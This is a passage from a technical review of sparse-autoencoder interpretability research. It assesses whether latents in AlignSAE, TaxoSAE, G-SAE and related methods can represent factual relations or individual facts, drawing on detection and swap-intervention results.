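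RAVEL scores are also a poor guide to how many latents an attribute needs. *C²R* adds a penalty to SAE training that reduces both splitting and absorption but leaves the RAVEL score about the same. Less splitting brings latents closer to a one-to-one match, but the score doesn't depend much on whether a concept has one latent or five, because a learned mask can select all of them. Scores also tended to be higher in SAEs with more than 400 latents active per token, well above the usual 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that allowing fewer active latents forces several concepts into the same latent.

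Small differences between SAEs also call for caution. Chanin tested one SAE five times with different random seeds and found that the overall RAVEL score had a standard deviation of only 0.001. But the share of successful changes varied by 0.019, so two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by about 0.075 on that measure before the difference was reliable. When Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each, a different variant had the highest share of successful changes for each seed. Targeted probe perturbation, the SAEBench test that removes latents and measures the effect on probes, was even less reliable. When it removed 500 latents, the score fell as training went on, as though an untrained SAE were better than a trained one.

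### Single latents in multiple-choice questions

More recently, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, changed one latent at a time and recorded the model's preferences among answers. They studied latents that predict when Gemma 3 models will answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, using eight data sets on subjects including general science, medicine and common misconceptions. These latents aren't candidates for relations, but the experiment indicates how much a single latent in a current SAE can affect an answer.

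They first tried to exclude latents that track the format. To do this, they presented the same question with different prompt templates and option orders, and gave each latent four scores for how much it depended on the option letter, the template, the order, and the text's topic or length. They converted the scores to percentiles and rejected any latent above the 80th percentile on at least one. If the four scores were independent, this rule would reject 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of latents whatever they represent, so rejection alone doesn't show that a latent merely tracks format. After this and several other filters, 55 latents remained for the main interventions.

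Nourbakhsh and colleagues set each of these latents to zero, to its average, or to one, two or four standard deviations above its current activation. Over the question and option tokens, these changes shifted the logit gap between the right answer and its strongest rival by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 when random active latents were changed. Only 102 of 41,280 interventions, or about one in 400, changed the model's answer. Of these, 35 turned a wrong answer into the right one and 36 did the reverse. The direction of a latent's effect was also unstable across templates and option orders.

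The moderate strengths probably explain part of this weakness. Success in Yang and colleagues' swap test depended heavily on strength, and four standard deviations may be too little here. The team also tested latents chosen by HalluSAE, an earlier method for detecting wrong answers. At the last token of the prompt, these shifted the gap by 1.76, over ten times as much as the team's own latents did there, but still didn't correct significantly more answers. And 95.5% of HalluSAE's latents failed the format check in every setting where the method had chosen them, far more than the rule would reject by construction.

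A latent that merely responds to how birth-city questions look could likewise change the logits considerably without helping the model find anyone's birth city.

### Neurons and traced computations

Liu and colleagues studied relation-specific neurons in Llama-2 models and found that many neurons contribute jointly to a relation and that no single one is sufficient. Some neurons served several relations, and switching off those for one relation sometimes improved the model's answers about another. This resembles the pattern in SAEs, where relations are spread over many latents and changing the latents for one relation can affect another. The spread is therefore not just a product of SAE training. The model may still have a cleaner direction for a relation that neither neurons nor latents align with, and the DAS results suggest that such directions exist for attributes.

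Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) report a more encouraging case in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Instead of an SAE, they used a cross-layer transcoder, a related network whose units imitate the computation of the model's feed-forward layers. They grouped the active units by hand, with one group for Texas and others concerned with capitals. When they replaced the Texas group with a California group, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

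The rest of the computation evidently still looked up a capital after the state had changed, so the model seems to represent the relation separately from the place it applies to, as a relation latent would require. But the swap changed a value (the state), not the relation, and it used groups of units that the researchers had assembled for a particular prompt. The result supports the idea that relations and values occupy separate parts of the computation, but it doesn't show that either has its own unit.

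### Whether a group of latents is enough

Defenders of SAEs can reply that a one-to-one match is an unnecessarily strict goal. Someone monitoring what a model is asked about can watch ten latents as easily as one, as long as the ten are known in advance.

The evidence supports this defence well for detection. In tests by Mueller and colleagues, about ten latents recovered most of the performance of a probe that used the whole activation vector, for every SAE type except ReLU. In Chanin's results for the Gemma Scope SAE, going from one latent to five raised accuracy from 0.72 to 0.85 on the five data sets of the original SAEBench probing test, and from 0.76 to 0.80 on a newer collection of 113 data sets. Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs with principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variance. The advantage of SAEs grew substantially between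 one latent and five, so the extra latents seem to add something specific to SAEs.

When a group contains hundreds of latents, however, a tester is no longer identifying a unit of meaning and is using the SAE mainly as another set of coordinates for the activation vector. Karvonen and colleagues treat 20 latents as a practical number for a person to inspect. Diera and Scherp use 256 per relation, and the masks in the early RAVEL tests are also well above 20. The ordinary SAE that Yang and colleagues tested on factual relations seems to have the same problem, with an effective number of latents per relation in the hundreds or thousands.

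The defence is weaker for control. *MIB* let the learning procedure choose whole sets of latents, and these still did slightly worse than sets of neurons. Side effects can also accumulate across a group. The effects of Mueller and colleagues' latents were almost perfectly additive, so activating ten latents for one concept would avoid unwanted changes to other concepts only if those changes happened to cancel. A tester could search for combinations in which they cancel, but this requires labelled examples of every concept involved. The same labels could be used to learn a direction, and learned directions did better than the latents in Chaudhary and Geiger's RAVEL comparisons and in *MIB*.

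## Autoencoders trained to give each relation its own latent

Ordinary SAE training does not specifically encourage a separate latent for a relation such as "birth city" or "employer". AlignSAE, which Yang and colleagues released in December 2025 and later published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, adds relation labels to the training. It reserves one latent, called a slot, for each relation on a list and trains that slot to be the most active on questions about its relation. The slots detect relations far better than ordinary latents do, but much of that success follows directly from the training. In several experiments, slots that identify every relation correctly have little control over the model's answer.

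### The data and the training

Yang and colleagues invented 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They used templates to write five short biographies of each person, and fine-tuned GPT-2 for 80,000 steps on the biographies and on questions about them. They then froze the model and trained one SAE on the activation vectors from each of its 12 layers. Each SAE had six slots and many more free latents, which had no labels. They give the number of free latents as 100,000 when describing this experiment, but in an appendix they give it as 10,000 or 100,000, depending on the task.

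This avoids many of the problems with real facts, because every answer is known and every person has a value for every relation. It also makes the task easier, because fine-tuning had already taught GPT-2 to distinguish the six kinds of question that the slots were meant to detect.

Each relation had two wordings for training and two for testing. The training wordings included "When was X born?" for birth date and "Where was X born?" for birth city. The held-out wordings included "What is X's birth date?" and "What is X's birth city?", so a slot that had only learned to respond to "when" would fail on them.

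Training had two stages. For the first 100 passes through the data, the SAE learned only to reconstruct activation vectors. For the next 500, it minimised the weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | error in the rebuilt activation vector | 1 |
| Sparsity | activity of the free latents | 0.001 |
| Binding | a low share of activity in the right slot, compared with the other five | 1 |
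| Orthogonality | covariance between slots and free latents | 0.01 |
| Value | wrong predictions of the answer's first token from the right slot's activation | 0.5 |

In the first stage, the free latents learn useful directions before the labels start to change the SAE. When Yang and colleagues skipped this stage, their measure of how strongly the free latents vary together rose from 4.76 to 157.80.

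The sparsity loss covers only the free latents, so a slot can fire alongside a more specific latent without increasing that loss. This removes one of the incentives for absorption. The orthogonality loss is meant to keep information about the relation out of the free latents, where it would duplicate what the slots encode.

The value loss trains a small network for each relation to predict the first token of the answer from a single number, the slot's activation. If the birth-city slot had the same activation for everyone, the network could do no better than guess the most common city. The loss therefore encourages the slot's activation to vary with the answer instead of marking only the relation. This effect can't have been strong enough to stop the slots from working as relation markers, because the swap test sets a slot to the same activation for everyone and usually still gets each person's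 own answer.

### What follows from the training

For a question about relation r, the binding loss is

−ln(e^(zᵣ) / Σₛ e^(zₛ))

where the sum runs over the six slots. Multinomial logistic regression, a standard linear probe, minimises the same loss. The only difference is that the slots pass through a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. So when the slots identify every relation at some layer, this mainly shows that a linear probe could do so as well. Yang and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the training produces the one-to-one match. They didn't discover six units in GPT-2. They built six units that read information from it.

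The labels alone can't produce a match, however. At layer 0, the same training put the right slot first on only 24% of questions. A high score at a middle layer is therefore evidence that the relation is easy to read there, but not that the model has a separate unit for it.

The binding loss also depends only on differences between slots, so adding the same amount to all six leaves it unchanged. Suppose the birth-city slot's activation is 5 on a birth-city question, where the other slots are at 3, and 6 on an employer question, where the employer slot is at 8. The correct slot has the highest activation both times, but no threshold on the birth-city slot would make it fire only on the first question. Diagonal accuracy can't detect this problem. Yang and colleagues' effective number of latents per relation is close to 1 at many layers, which suggests that the wrong slots are usually barely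 active, but an F1 score for each slot would test this directly.

The decoder directions also follow largely from the training. Suppose each slot fires with strength a on its own relation and is otherwise silent, and the free latents are uncorrelated with the slots. Reconstruction error is then lowest when, for any two relations r and s,

a(dᵣ − dₛ) = μᵣ − μₛ

where μᵣ is the average activation vector on questions about r. Turning off slot s and setting slot r to strength a adds exactly the difference between the two averages. This is the labelled swap from the section on claims, which requires no SAE at all. Under these ideal conditions, AlignSAE would match that method's success rate but couldn't beat it. Any advantage over labelled averages would have to come from departures from the ideal, or from the convenience of having detection and control in one unit.

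Training doesn't directly optimize for successful swaps, though, because the swap test doesn't use the networks for the value loss and GPT-2 stays frozen. The swap results are therefore less circular than the detection results.

### Results on six relations

The best layer was layer 6, in the middle of the model. Its diagonal accuracy was 1.00, and on the held-out wordings the right slot was the most active on 91.2% of questions. There are only 12 held-out wordings, two for each relation. If the slots failed on every question with one wording and were right on all the others, the score would be 91.7%, so the average could hide a relation whose slot depends heavily on the wording. The test also covers no new people.

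The swap test worked best at a strength of 2, with a success rate of 85%. The failures at that strength were very uneven across target relations:

| Relation the swap was meant to produce | Failed swaps | Share of failures with the right type of answer |
|---|---|---|
| birth city | 56 | 64% |
| university | 52 | 81% |
| birth date | 20 | 100% |
| work city | 16 | 56% |
| employer | 9 | 89% |
| major | 1 | 100% |

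If the 1,000 trials were spread evenly over the targets, the success rate was about 66% for birth city and 99% for major. The average of 85% is too favourable to support a claim about the whole list, because such a claim depends on the weakest relation.

Most failed swaps still produced the right type of answer. In one failure, at a strength of 10, the swap was meant to change a question about where Jesse Kian Tate went to college into one about his major. GPT-2 answered "Geography", but his major was physical therapy. Yang and colleagues take such cases as evidence that the slot controls the kind of attribute even when the model gives the wrong value.

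Their tests on neutral prompts show the same effect, though these prompts name no person whose birth date or major the model could retrieve. After openings such as "Once upon a time,", activating the birth-date slot made the model begin with a date, and activating the major slot made it begin with a field of study. The slots thus promote a type of answer, in addition to whatever they do to retrieve the right one. The successful swaps can't come from answer type alone, because a typical date or university would rarely be right for the person in the question.

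### The mutual information gap

The six slots had an average mutual information gap of 0.173, which ranged from 0.146 to 0.192 across relations. As calculated earlier, perfect slots would score 0.93 if each relation is a yes/no label and 0 if the relation is one label with six values.

The paper's formula divides by the entropy of the individual concept, which suggests that the labels are yes/no. If so, the slots reach less than a fifth of the maximum, which is hard to reconcile with perfect diagonal accuracy and with the wrong slots being mostly inactive.

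A mixture of the two definitions would fit better. If the information is measured about a yes/no label but divided by the entropy of the six-valued label, perfect slots score 0.602/2.585 = 0.23, and 0.173 is about three quarters of that. The mixture would also help to explain why the gap fell to 0.035 in a later test with 20 relations, even though diagonal accuracy was 100%. Going from six relations to 20 lowers the mixture's maximum score from 0.23 to 0.07, whereas using yes/no labels for both steps raises the maximum from 0.93 to 0.99. This is a conjecture about how the team computed the score, and scoring the true labels in place of the slots would settle it.

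### Ninety-one relations

Yang and colleagues also trained 91 slots on relations from FB15K, a data set of real facts, with up to 90 subjects for each relation. Diagonal accuracy was 95.6%. The correct slot ranked first on 75.7% of questions with unseen wordings and subjects, compared with 1.1% by chance. Two of the relations with the weakest results had only four and six training subjects.

The method scales well beyond six relations, but errors are much more common on unseen questions. Differences between the subjects may also have made the relations easier to tell apart. The data set's subjects include symptoms, films and counties, so a slot could identify "symptom of" just from the mention of a symptom. The 18 relations about films are a better test because their subjects are all films, but an average over 91 relations doesn't show how well the slots separate those 18 from one another.

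These results concern detection only. They don't show whether activating one of the 91 slots would change an answer.

### Detection without control, and control without detection

The two directions differed most on two-step questions, such as "Who is the friend of the report of Avery?" Dominic reports to Avery and Gerald is Dominic's friend, so the model has to answer "Dominic Gerald". The slot for "reports to" should be the most active when the model produces "Dominic", and the slot for "friend of" when it produces "Gerald". Yang and colleagues used 20 relations and 8,000 such questions, half of them for training.

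Diagonal accuracy was 100%, but swaps succeeded at most 7.86% of the time, at a strength of about 50. With an ordinary SAE, they succeeded at most 2.7% of the time. Yang and colleagues conclude that binding a slot to a relation doesn't guarantee full control. They attribute the gap to the fact that the intervention changes one token's vector in one layer, while the model computes the final answer using information from all the earlier tokens.

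That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Later layers can also reread the relation from earlier tokens in one-step questions, yet swaps still succeed there 85% of the time, so combining two relations must somehow make the difference. A tester could repeat the swap with labelled averages at the same token and layer. If that also failed, the problem would be the place of the intervention, and if it succeeded, the problem would be the slots. Swapping at every token of the question would also test the explanation, because it would change the earlier tokens that later layers can reread. In both tests, the success rate is informative only for target questions that GPT-2 can answer without an intervention.

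The two-step model also showed grokking, a sudden rise in accuracy on unseen questions after a long period of little progress. Plots of the slots' activations show no grouping by relation at epoch 5, clusters starting to form by epoch 25, and 20 separate clusters by epoch 100. If these are epochs of GPT-2's own training, the plots suggest that the slots can separate the relations cleanly only after the model has learned to represent them, which would be consistent with the failure at layer 0.

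Yang and colleagues found the opposite disagreement when they removed the value loss from the six-relation SAE. Diagonal accuracy fell to near chance, yet swaps succeeded in 72% of trials at a strength of 100. The slots' activations no longer identified the relation, but the slots' decoder directions could still select one.

The drop in detection is surprising, because the binding loss trains detection directly and was still in place. The value loss is supposed to make slots useful for predicting answers, so there is no obvious reason a linear classifier should fail without it. The ReLU may be the cause. A slot that is at zero on every question gets no training signal from the binding loss and can't recover, but it keeps the decoder direction it had already learned. Counting the questions on which each slot is at zero would test this.

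The full method worked best at a strength of 2, so a slot that needs a strength of 100 may push the model towards a relation without doing anything similar in normal use.

### What the paper leaves unclear

Yang and colleagues report a swap success rate of 94.8% in the abstract but 84.7% in the results table. The lower figure is safer to cite because it agrees with the 154 failures they analyse. Counting failed swaps that gave the right type of answer as successes would give 96%, so it doesn't explain the higher figure.

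They also describe both interventions from the section on swaps. Leaving the original relation's slot on makes the test harder than turning it off, so 85% could be a strong or a more modest result, depending on which intervention produced it.

Accounts of the token position also differ. One passage mentions an average over the whole question, others specify the question's last token, and the definition of diagonal accuracy refers to the answer token. Most of the detailed descriptions indicate the question's last token, which avoids the problems described earlier with the other two positions.

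### A successor with 18 relations

*TaxoSAE* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, tests a related design and describes its procedure more fully. It arranges 18 relations in a hierarchy. For example, "birth city" falls under "place of birth", which falls under "life places". Each level has its own SAE, and the three are stacked. The first reads GPT-2's activation vector and has a slot for each of the 18 specific relations. Each higher SAE reads the reconstruction from the one below and has slots for broader relations. Another 20 slots at each level represent the people in the questions, so that the relation and the subject have separate latents.

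A general slot learns to fire whenever the slot for one of its specific relations does, instead of staying inactive as in absorption. This directly addresses the problem of how finely to divide the relations.

For the 18 specific relations, the right slot led on every question, including those with new wordings and new forms of the people's names. Swaps succeeded in 84.7% of 2,550 trials. Guo and colleagues ran the same tests on an ordinary SAE. For each relation, they used labels to pick the single latent whose average activation most exceeded its average on any other relation:

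| | Relation identified | Successful swaps | Effective number of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxoSAE slots | 100% | 84.7% | 3.2 |
| Latents picked from an ordinary SAE | 77.9% | 81.8% | 361 |

Training with relation labels greatly improved detection and concentrated each relation on fewer latents, but it hardly changed control. The swap rate differed by 2.9 points, which is too small to rely on, since Guo and colleagues treat a 7.6-point change in the same rate in another comparison as within the variation between training seeds.

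With the ordinary SAE, one latent was enough to retrieve the correct fact about the same person in four out of five trials. But each relation also activated hundreds of other latents, so the match isn't one-to-one. The SAE was also trained only on questions about these relations, unlike the public SAEs in the previous section, and the swap needed a strength of 200. Supervision improved control more on a second model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, where 60.5% of swaps succeeded with supervision and 44.1% without it. That comparison used a single seed and a layer that the team hadn't tuned.

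Guo and colleagues also report that switching off a slot reduced accuracy on its own relation to 0% and left accuracy on the others at 100%. This is strong evidence that the slots can be selective, but the test went beyond removing the slot. They multiplied its activation by 1 − β and tried values of β from 1 to 160. A β of 1 sets the activation to zero, while a β of 10 reverses its sign and makes it nine times as large. The result therefore shows that pushing against a slot's direction suppresses one relation, but it doesn't show that the model fails on that relation when the slot is only set to zero.

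**Testing the losses.** Guo and colleagues removed one loss at a time and retrained, which provides a check on the purposes that Yang and colleagues gave for them:

| Loss removed | Relation identified | Successful swaps | Effective number of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 84.7% | 3.2 |
| binding | 0% | 1.3% | 4.3 |
| value | 100% | 82.0% | 4.0 |
| orthogonality between relation slots and free latents | 100% | 88.6% | 2.2 |

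Only the binding loss is essential for the specific relations. Detection still works without the value loss, so removing that loss doesn't always cause the collapse seen in AlignSAE. TaxoSAE's encoder has no ReLU, which is consistent with the explanation that AlignSAE's slots got stuck at zero, although the two designs differ in other ways. The orthogonality loss is meant to keep relations out of the free latents, but relations were more concentrated without it.

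The value loss and the orthogonality loss both seem to help with broader relations. Swapping one intermediate relation for another, such as "place of birth" for "employment", succeeded in 41.8% of trials with all the losses, 15.2% without the value loss, and 24.2% without the orthogonality loss.

**Testing the layers.** Guo and colleagues trained a separate stack on each layer of GPT-2:

| Layer | Relation identified | Successful swaps |
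|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.1% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 100% | 11.4% |
| 4 | 100% | 65.5% |
| 6 | 100% | 84.7% |
| 9 | 100% | 63.8% |
| 12 | 100% | 53.5% |

Detection is perfect at layer 2, where there is almost no control, and from layer 4 on, where control ranges from 54% to 85%. A detection score is therefore a poor guide to how well a swap will work. The low control rates in early layers also support part of Yang and colleagues' explanation for the two-step failures. A change made at the last token of the question in layer 2 comes before much of the information about the relation has reached that token, so later layers can overwrite the change.

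Guo and colleagues also put the slots for all three levels into one SAE, as a version of AlignSAE for hierarchies. It identified every specific relation, but only 5.5% of swaps succeeded. They attribute the low success rate to the broader slots, because after a swap from birth city to employer, the slots for "place of birth" and "life places" are still active and conflict with the change.

If that were the whole explanation, swaps between relations with the same broader slots should work. With 18 relations in six groups, such swaps make up at least 12% of all pairs. Only 5.5% of all swaps succeeded, so more than half of these failed even if they account for every success. The choice of intervention strength may be part of the reason. The best result came at 20, the lowest strength the team tried, whereas the original AlignSAE worked best at 2. Weaker interventions might have done better,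 so this is not good evidence that AlignSAE's own swap result fails to replicate.

The higher levels provide some evidence that the slots respond to meaning. For 24 unseen relations that had no slot of their own, such as "spouse" and "high school", the right intermediate slot led on 91.4% of questions, compared with 75.9% for latents picked from an ordinary SAE. But the SAE with slots mostly classified "advisor" under immediate family instead of education. Guo and colleagues point out that "Who is X's advisor?" is phrased like the questions about relatives, so wording still influences the slots.

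### G-SAE and its monosemanticity score

Another approach treats each concept as a separate yes/no question. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, reserve latents for labelled concepts in an SAE they call G-SAE (guided SAE). The activation f of each reserved latent lies between 0 and 1, and training adds the loss

−[y ln f + (1 − y) ln(1 − f)]

where y is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. Unlike AlignSAE's binding loss, this trains each latent to be on or off in absolute terms, so several concepts can be present at once and a latent can be silent when none is. That suits ordinary text, in which a sentence may mention two relations or none.

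Härle and colleagues tested G-SAE on Llama-3-8B with toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information, such as names and phone numbers. None of these is a relation. To measure how well one latent represents one concept, they use

score = a₀ × (local + global) / 2

Here a₀ is the accuracy of the best single latent. The local part is 2(a₀ − a₁), where a₁ is the accuracy of the best remaining latent after the first is removed. The global part is 1 minus the average gain in accuracy from using more latents. A perfect latent scores 1 because it identifies the concept by itself, the other latents do no better than chance (0.5), and adding them doesn't improve accuracy.

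The average score was 0.52 for G-SAE and 0.27 for an ordinary SAE, which needed 41 latents on average to match the accuracy of one supervised latent. For all 26 concepts, the best latent was the one that training had reserved. The values of a₁ below follow from the published local scores:

| Concept | Ordinary SAE: best latent | G-SAE: best latent | G-SAE: best remaining latent |
|---|---|---|---|
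| Toxicity | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Shakespearean style | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Private information (average) | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

When the reserved latent is removed, other latents still detect the concept about as accurately as the best latent in an ordinary SAE. Training with labels therefore adds a good detector without removing the information from the rest of the SAE. If the same happened with relations, the supervised latent would be the best match for its relation but not the only one. Härle and colleagues also observed slight activity on related concepts and suggest adding a loss that reduces correlations between latents. AlignSAE's orthogonality loss does something similar, but TaxoSAE's results give some reason to doubt that it works as intended.

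Fine-tuning can also add such latents to an existing SAE. The score was 0.46 for Shakespearean style and 0.33 for private information, compared with 0.37 and 0.24 when the labels were added from the start, but reconstruction was somewhat worse.

In steering, G-SAE beat an ordinary SAE on every task, but its lead over a simple direction computed from labels was less consistent. The success rate, which combines the presence of the concept with the quality of the text, was 0.98 for G-SAE against 0.97 for the label-based direction in reducing toxicity, 0.72 against 0.66 for Shakespearean style, and 0.53 against 0.42 for private information. The two tied at 0.82 when steering toxicity and style together. These tests show that the latent can make a text less toxic or more Shakespearean, which is easier than retrieving a particular person's university.

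### Training for control as well

Several newer methods also use predefined concepts, and some check or train control separately from detection. *CASL* (2026) trains an SAE on an image generator, learns a linear mapping from its latents to labelled concepts, and then intervenes to check the effect on the image. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) drops the encoder and learns a decoder for predefined combinations of concepts, which it tests on the prompts of another image generator.

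*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds a separate loss for steering. It passes the SAE's reconstruction back through the concept encoder and adjusts the decoder until the encoder recovers the intended concepts. This makes each latent's encoder and decoder agree, which the ordinary losses don't guarantee. But the encoder acts as a probe here, so a decoder direction that satisfies this loss may still have no effect on the model's output.

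*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further by training the language model itself. Its pretraining labels mark which concepts appear in a passage. For steering, four additional training phases use labels for individual tokens and train the model to respond when a concept's vector is added to its activations. Scores on the steering benchmark improved, while general performance stayed about the same. Training a model this way on relations might produce slots that pass both tests. But those slots would be part of how that model works, so their success would be weak evidence about whether a model trained in the usual way has a unit for "birth city".

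## Whether a latent can stand for a single fact

A latent for the fact (Marie Curie, birth city, Warsaw) would have to be far more selective than a latent for the relation "birth city". Representing every fact the model has learned with its own latent would also require many more latents than representing each relation with one.

### Counting the latents

Suppose an SAE has to represent questions that each ask about one of 100 people and one of six relations. If it has one latent for each person and one for each relation, it needs 100 + 6 = 106 latents, and two fire on each question. If it has one latent for every combination, only one fires on each question, but it needs 100 × 6 = 600.

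For 1,000 people and six relations, one latent per person and per relation makes 1,006 latents, while one per fact makes 6,000. The AlignSAE biographies cover 1,000 people, and Yang and colleagues reserved only six latents for them, one per relation. An SAE with 65,000 latents could give each of six facts per person its own latent for fewer than 11,000 people, even if it represented nothing else.

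The sparsity penalty can favour either separate latents for a person and a relation or one latent for each combination. Suppose the activation vector is the sum of a person's direction and a relation's direction, at right angles and each of length 1. As in the earlier calculation for absorption, the penalty is then 2λ with two separate latents and about 1.41λ with one latent along the sum. An SAE with 600 spare latents therefore does better with one per combination, even though the vector is only a sum of two parts.

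With 106 latents, separate coding works better, because 106 combination latents would leave the other 494 combinations poorly reconstructed. With 300, the SAE could keep the separate latents and add 194 for particular combinations, which lowers the average penalty to 1.81λ if all combinations are equally common. If some are more common, giving latents to those lowers the penalty most. Fusing the parts has no such advantage in a TopK SAE that allows two or more active latents per input, although on ordinary text other concepts also count toward that limit.

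A latent for a whole fact in a very wide SAE could therefore result from the sparsity penalty, so it would be weak evidence that the language model itself has a unit for that fact.

### What a single number can carry

A relation latent doesn't contain individual facts. For example, a latent for "attended university" adds the same vector for every person at a given activation strength, so by itself it could lead to only one university, even for 1,000 people who attended 200 different ones.

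An activation that varied from person to person could in principle do better, with 1.00 standing for Paris, 1.01 for Zurich and so on. But it would need enough precision to separate 200 values, and something else would have to look up the university first to set the activation, so the latent would only encode an answer found elsewhere.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, show one way a model can divide this work. They trained a one-layer transformer on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with 2 to 16 relations. Their theory predicts that each subject's vector is the sum of its answers for all the relations, and that the feed-forward layer uses the relation to pick out one of them. They prove that, for N subjects and R relations, it is enough for the number of dimensions in the vectors to be proportional to R log N.

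The trained models fitted this account. Where the vectors were long enough, a linear map for each relation recovered nearly every answer from the subject's vector. The team then froze the model, invented new facts and computed new subject vectors to hold them. The frozen model answered many questions about the new facts, which it couldn't have done if its feed-forward layer had stored the old facts one by one. When the vectors were too short, 78% to 84% of the errors were the subject's correct answer for a different relation.

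The evidence from real language models is only correlational. On questions about facts that three Llama and Qwen models answered correctly, linear maps from the subject's vector predicted the first token of the answer correctly 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. This fits the idea that the subject's vector supplies the content and the relation selects from it, but it doesn't show that the models retrieve facts this way.

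### A toy model that adds entity and relation

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026) tests directly whether SAEs recover combinations of an entity and a relation. It uses a model small enough for the researchers to work out how the model finds each answer. *Investigating Relational Composition*, a write-up by a project member, gives most of the details.

The model has two layers with two attention heads each and no feed-forward layers. Each prompt lists five to eight facts in the order entity, relation, answer, and then gives a relation and an entity. The model has to return the matching answer. Because the question puts the relation before the entity, the model can't answer by continuing a repeated sequence. It reached 100% accuracy after training on 16 million examples.

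The researchers found that the model works in two steps:

1. At the comma after each fact, one head in the first layer writes an "address", which identifies the entity and the relation. The other head writes the answer.
2. At the question mark, the second layer compares the question's entity and relation with all the addresses and copies the answer from the one that matches. Each of its two heads gave the right comma the highest score in all 8,000 test prompts.

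A linear probe identified the combination of entity and relation from the address with 100% accuracy. The team then averaged the address vectors for each of 1,000 combinations and fitted

address ≈ μ + u + v

where μ is the same for all combinations, u depends only on the entity and v only on the relation. This sum explained 99.8% of the variance among the averages. The model therefore has hardly anything in its addresses that is specific to one combination.

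The perfect probe accuracy is consistent with this. Suppose all the entity and relation directions are orthogonal unit vectors. The dot product of an address with u + v is then 2 if both the entity and the relation match, 1 if only one matches and 0 if neither does. A probe can pick the combination with the highest value. A ReLU latent with a threshold of 1.5 could also fire for only one combination, even though the model has no separate direction for that combination.

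To test whether the model uses the addresses, the researchers copied the address of the right fact onto a wrong one in the same prompt. The model then favored neither answer. When they also corrupted the original address, the model switched to the wrong fact's answer. On average, the wrong answer's logit minus the right answer's went from −24.46 to +24.49.

They trained two SAEs with 1,024 latents, about eight of which could fire at a time. One read the output of the address head, and the other read the full activation vector after the first layer, which also contains the answer. The SAEs explained 99.9% and 99.7% of the variance, and the model kept its full accuracy when it ran on reconstructions. For each item, such as a particular entity, the team found the latent with the highest F1 score, then averaged these scores:

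| What the latent should detect | SAE | Average best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | address head | 0.585 |
| Relation | address head | 0.778 |
| Entity and relation together | full vector | 0.195 |
| Answer | full vector | 0.958 |

The score of 0.195 may be even less impressive than it looks, because a latent that detects only the entity could score almost as high. If the 1,000 combinations come from 100 entities and ten relations, a latent that fires only for one entity, whatever the relation, has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1 for each of that entity's combinations, which gives an F1 score of 0.18.

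The SAEs had just enough latents for one per combination of entity and relation, but because eight latents could be active at once, training put little pressure on them to combine the two in a single latent. A wider or sparser SAE might have combined them. The low scores for entities and relations are harder to explain, because coding them separately would have needed far fewer latents than were available. The team also changed whole address vectors rather than individual latents, so the experiment shows that the model uses the address, but it doesn't show how any single latent affects the answer.

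In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), Wattenberg and Viégas had warned of two problems of this kind. The way a model combines vectors might produce several "echo" vectors for one concept, or it might hide relational information, which they call "dark matter", from a search for meaningful directions. The write-up presents its result as a small example of this concern, not a full demonstration.

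A plain sum of vectors also loses the order of the parts. "Ann taught Ben" and "Ben taught Ann" contain the same parts, so their sums would be identical. In the toy transformer of *Order by Scale*, the order depends on the relative size of the parts. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* studies SAEs trained on such a model. One latent's activation correlated at 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first input than to the second. Scaling that latent swapped 49.8% of all outputs, and 77.8% of those for which it was active. A tester who recorded only whether the latent fired would have missed the information in its strength.

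### How larger models pair entities with attributes

A prompt can pair any name with any country, including pairs that never occurred in training. With 1,000 names and 200 countries there are 200,000 possible pairs, so a model needs some reusable way to mark which items belong together. Research on entity-attribute pairing has looked for these marks. It covers facts stated in the prompt, not facts stored in the model's weights, but it shows how a model can represent a fact without a unit dedicated to it.

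In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) used prompts that state where two people live, such as Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that LLaMA-30B adds matching vectors, called binding IDs, to "Alice" and "France", and a different matching pair to "Bob" and "Thailand", and that it answers a question about Bob by retrieving the country whose ID matches his.

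They estimated the difference between the first and second ID by averaging over 500 samples, then used it to exchange the IDs of the two countries. The table gives accuracy according to the original prompt, so a complete exchange should bring it to zero:

| IDs exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
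| People | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 0.97 or higher. The IDs also carried over between tasks. In prompts with three people, where chance is 0.33, IDs estimated from a task about coloured shapes gave an accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.88 for IDs estimated from the task being tested.

If an SAE had a latent for the first binding ID, it would fire on Alice and France in one prompt and on a green square in another. Someone who looked only at the first prompt could easily mistake it for a latent for Alice's country. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism, so it doesn't use these IDs for every task.

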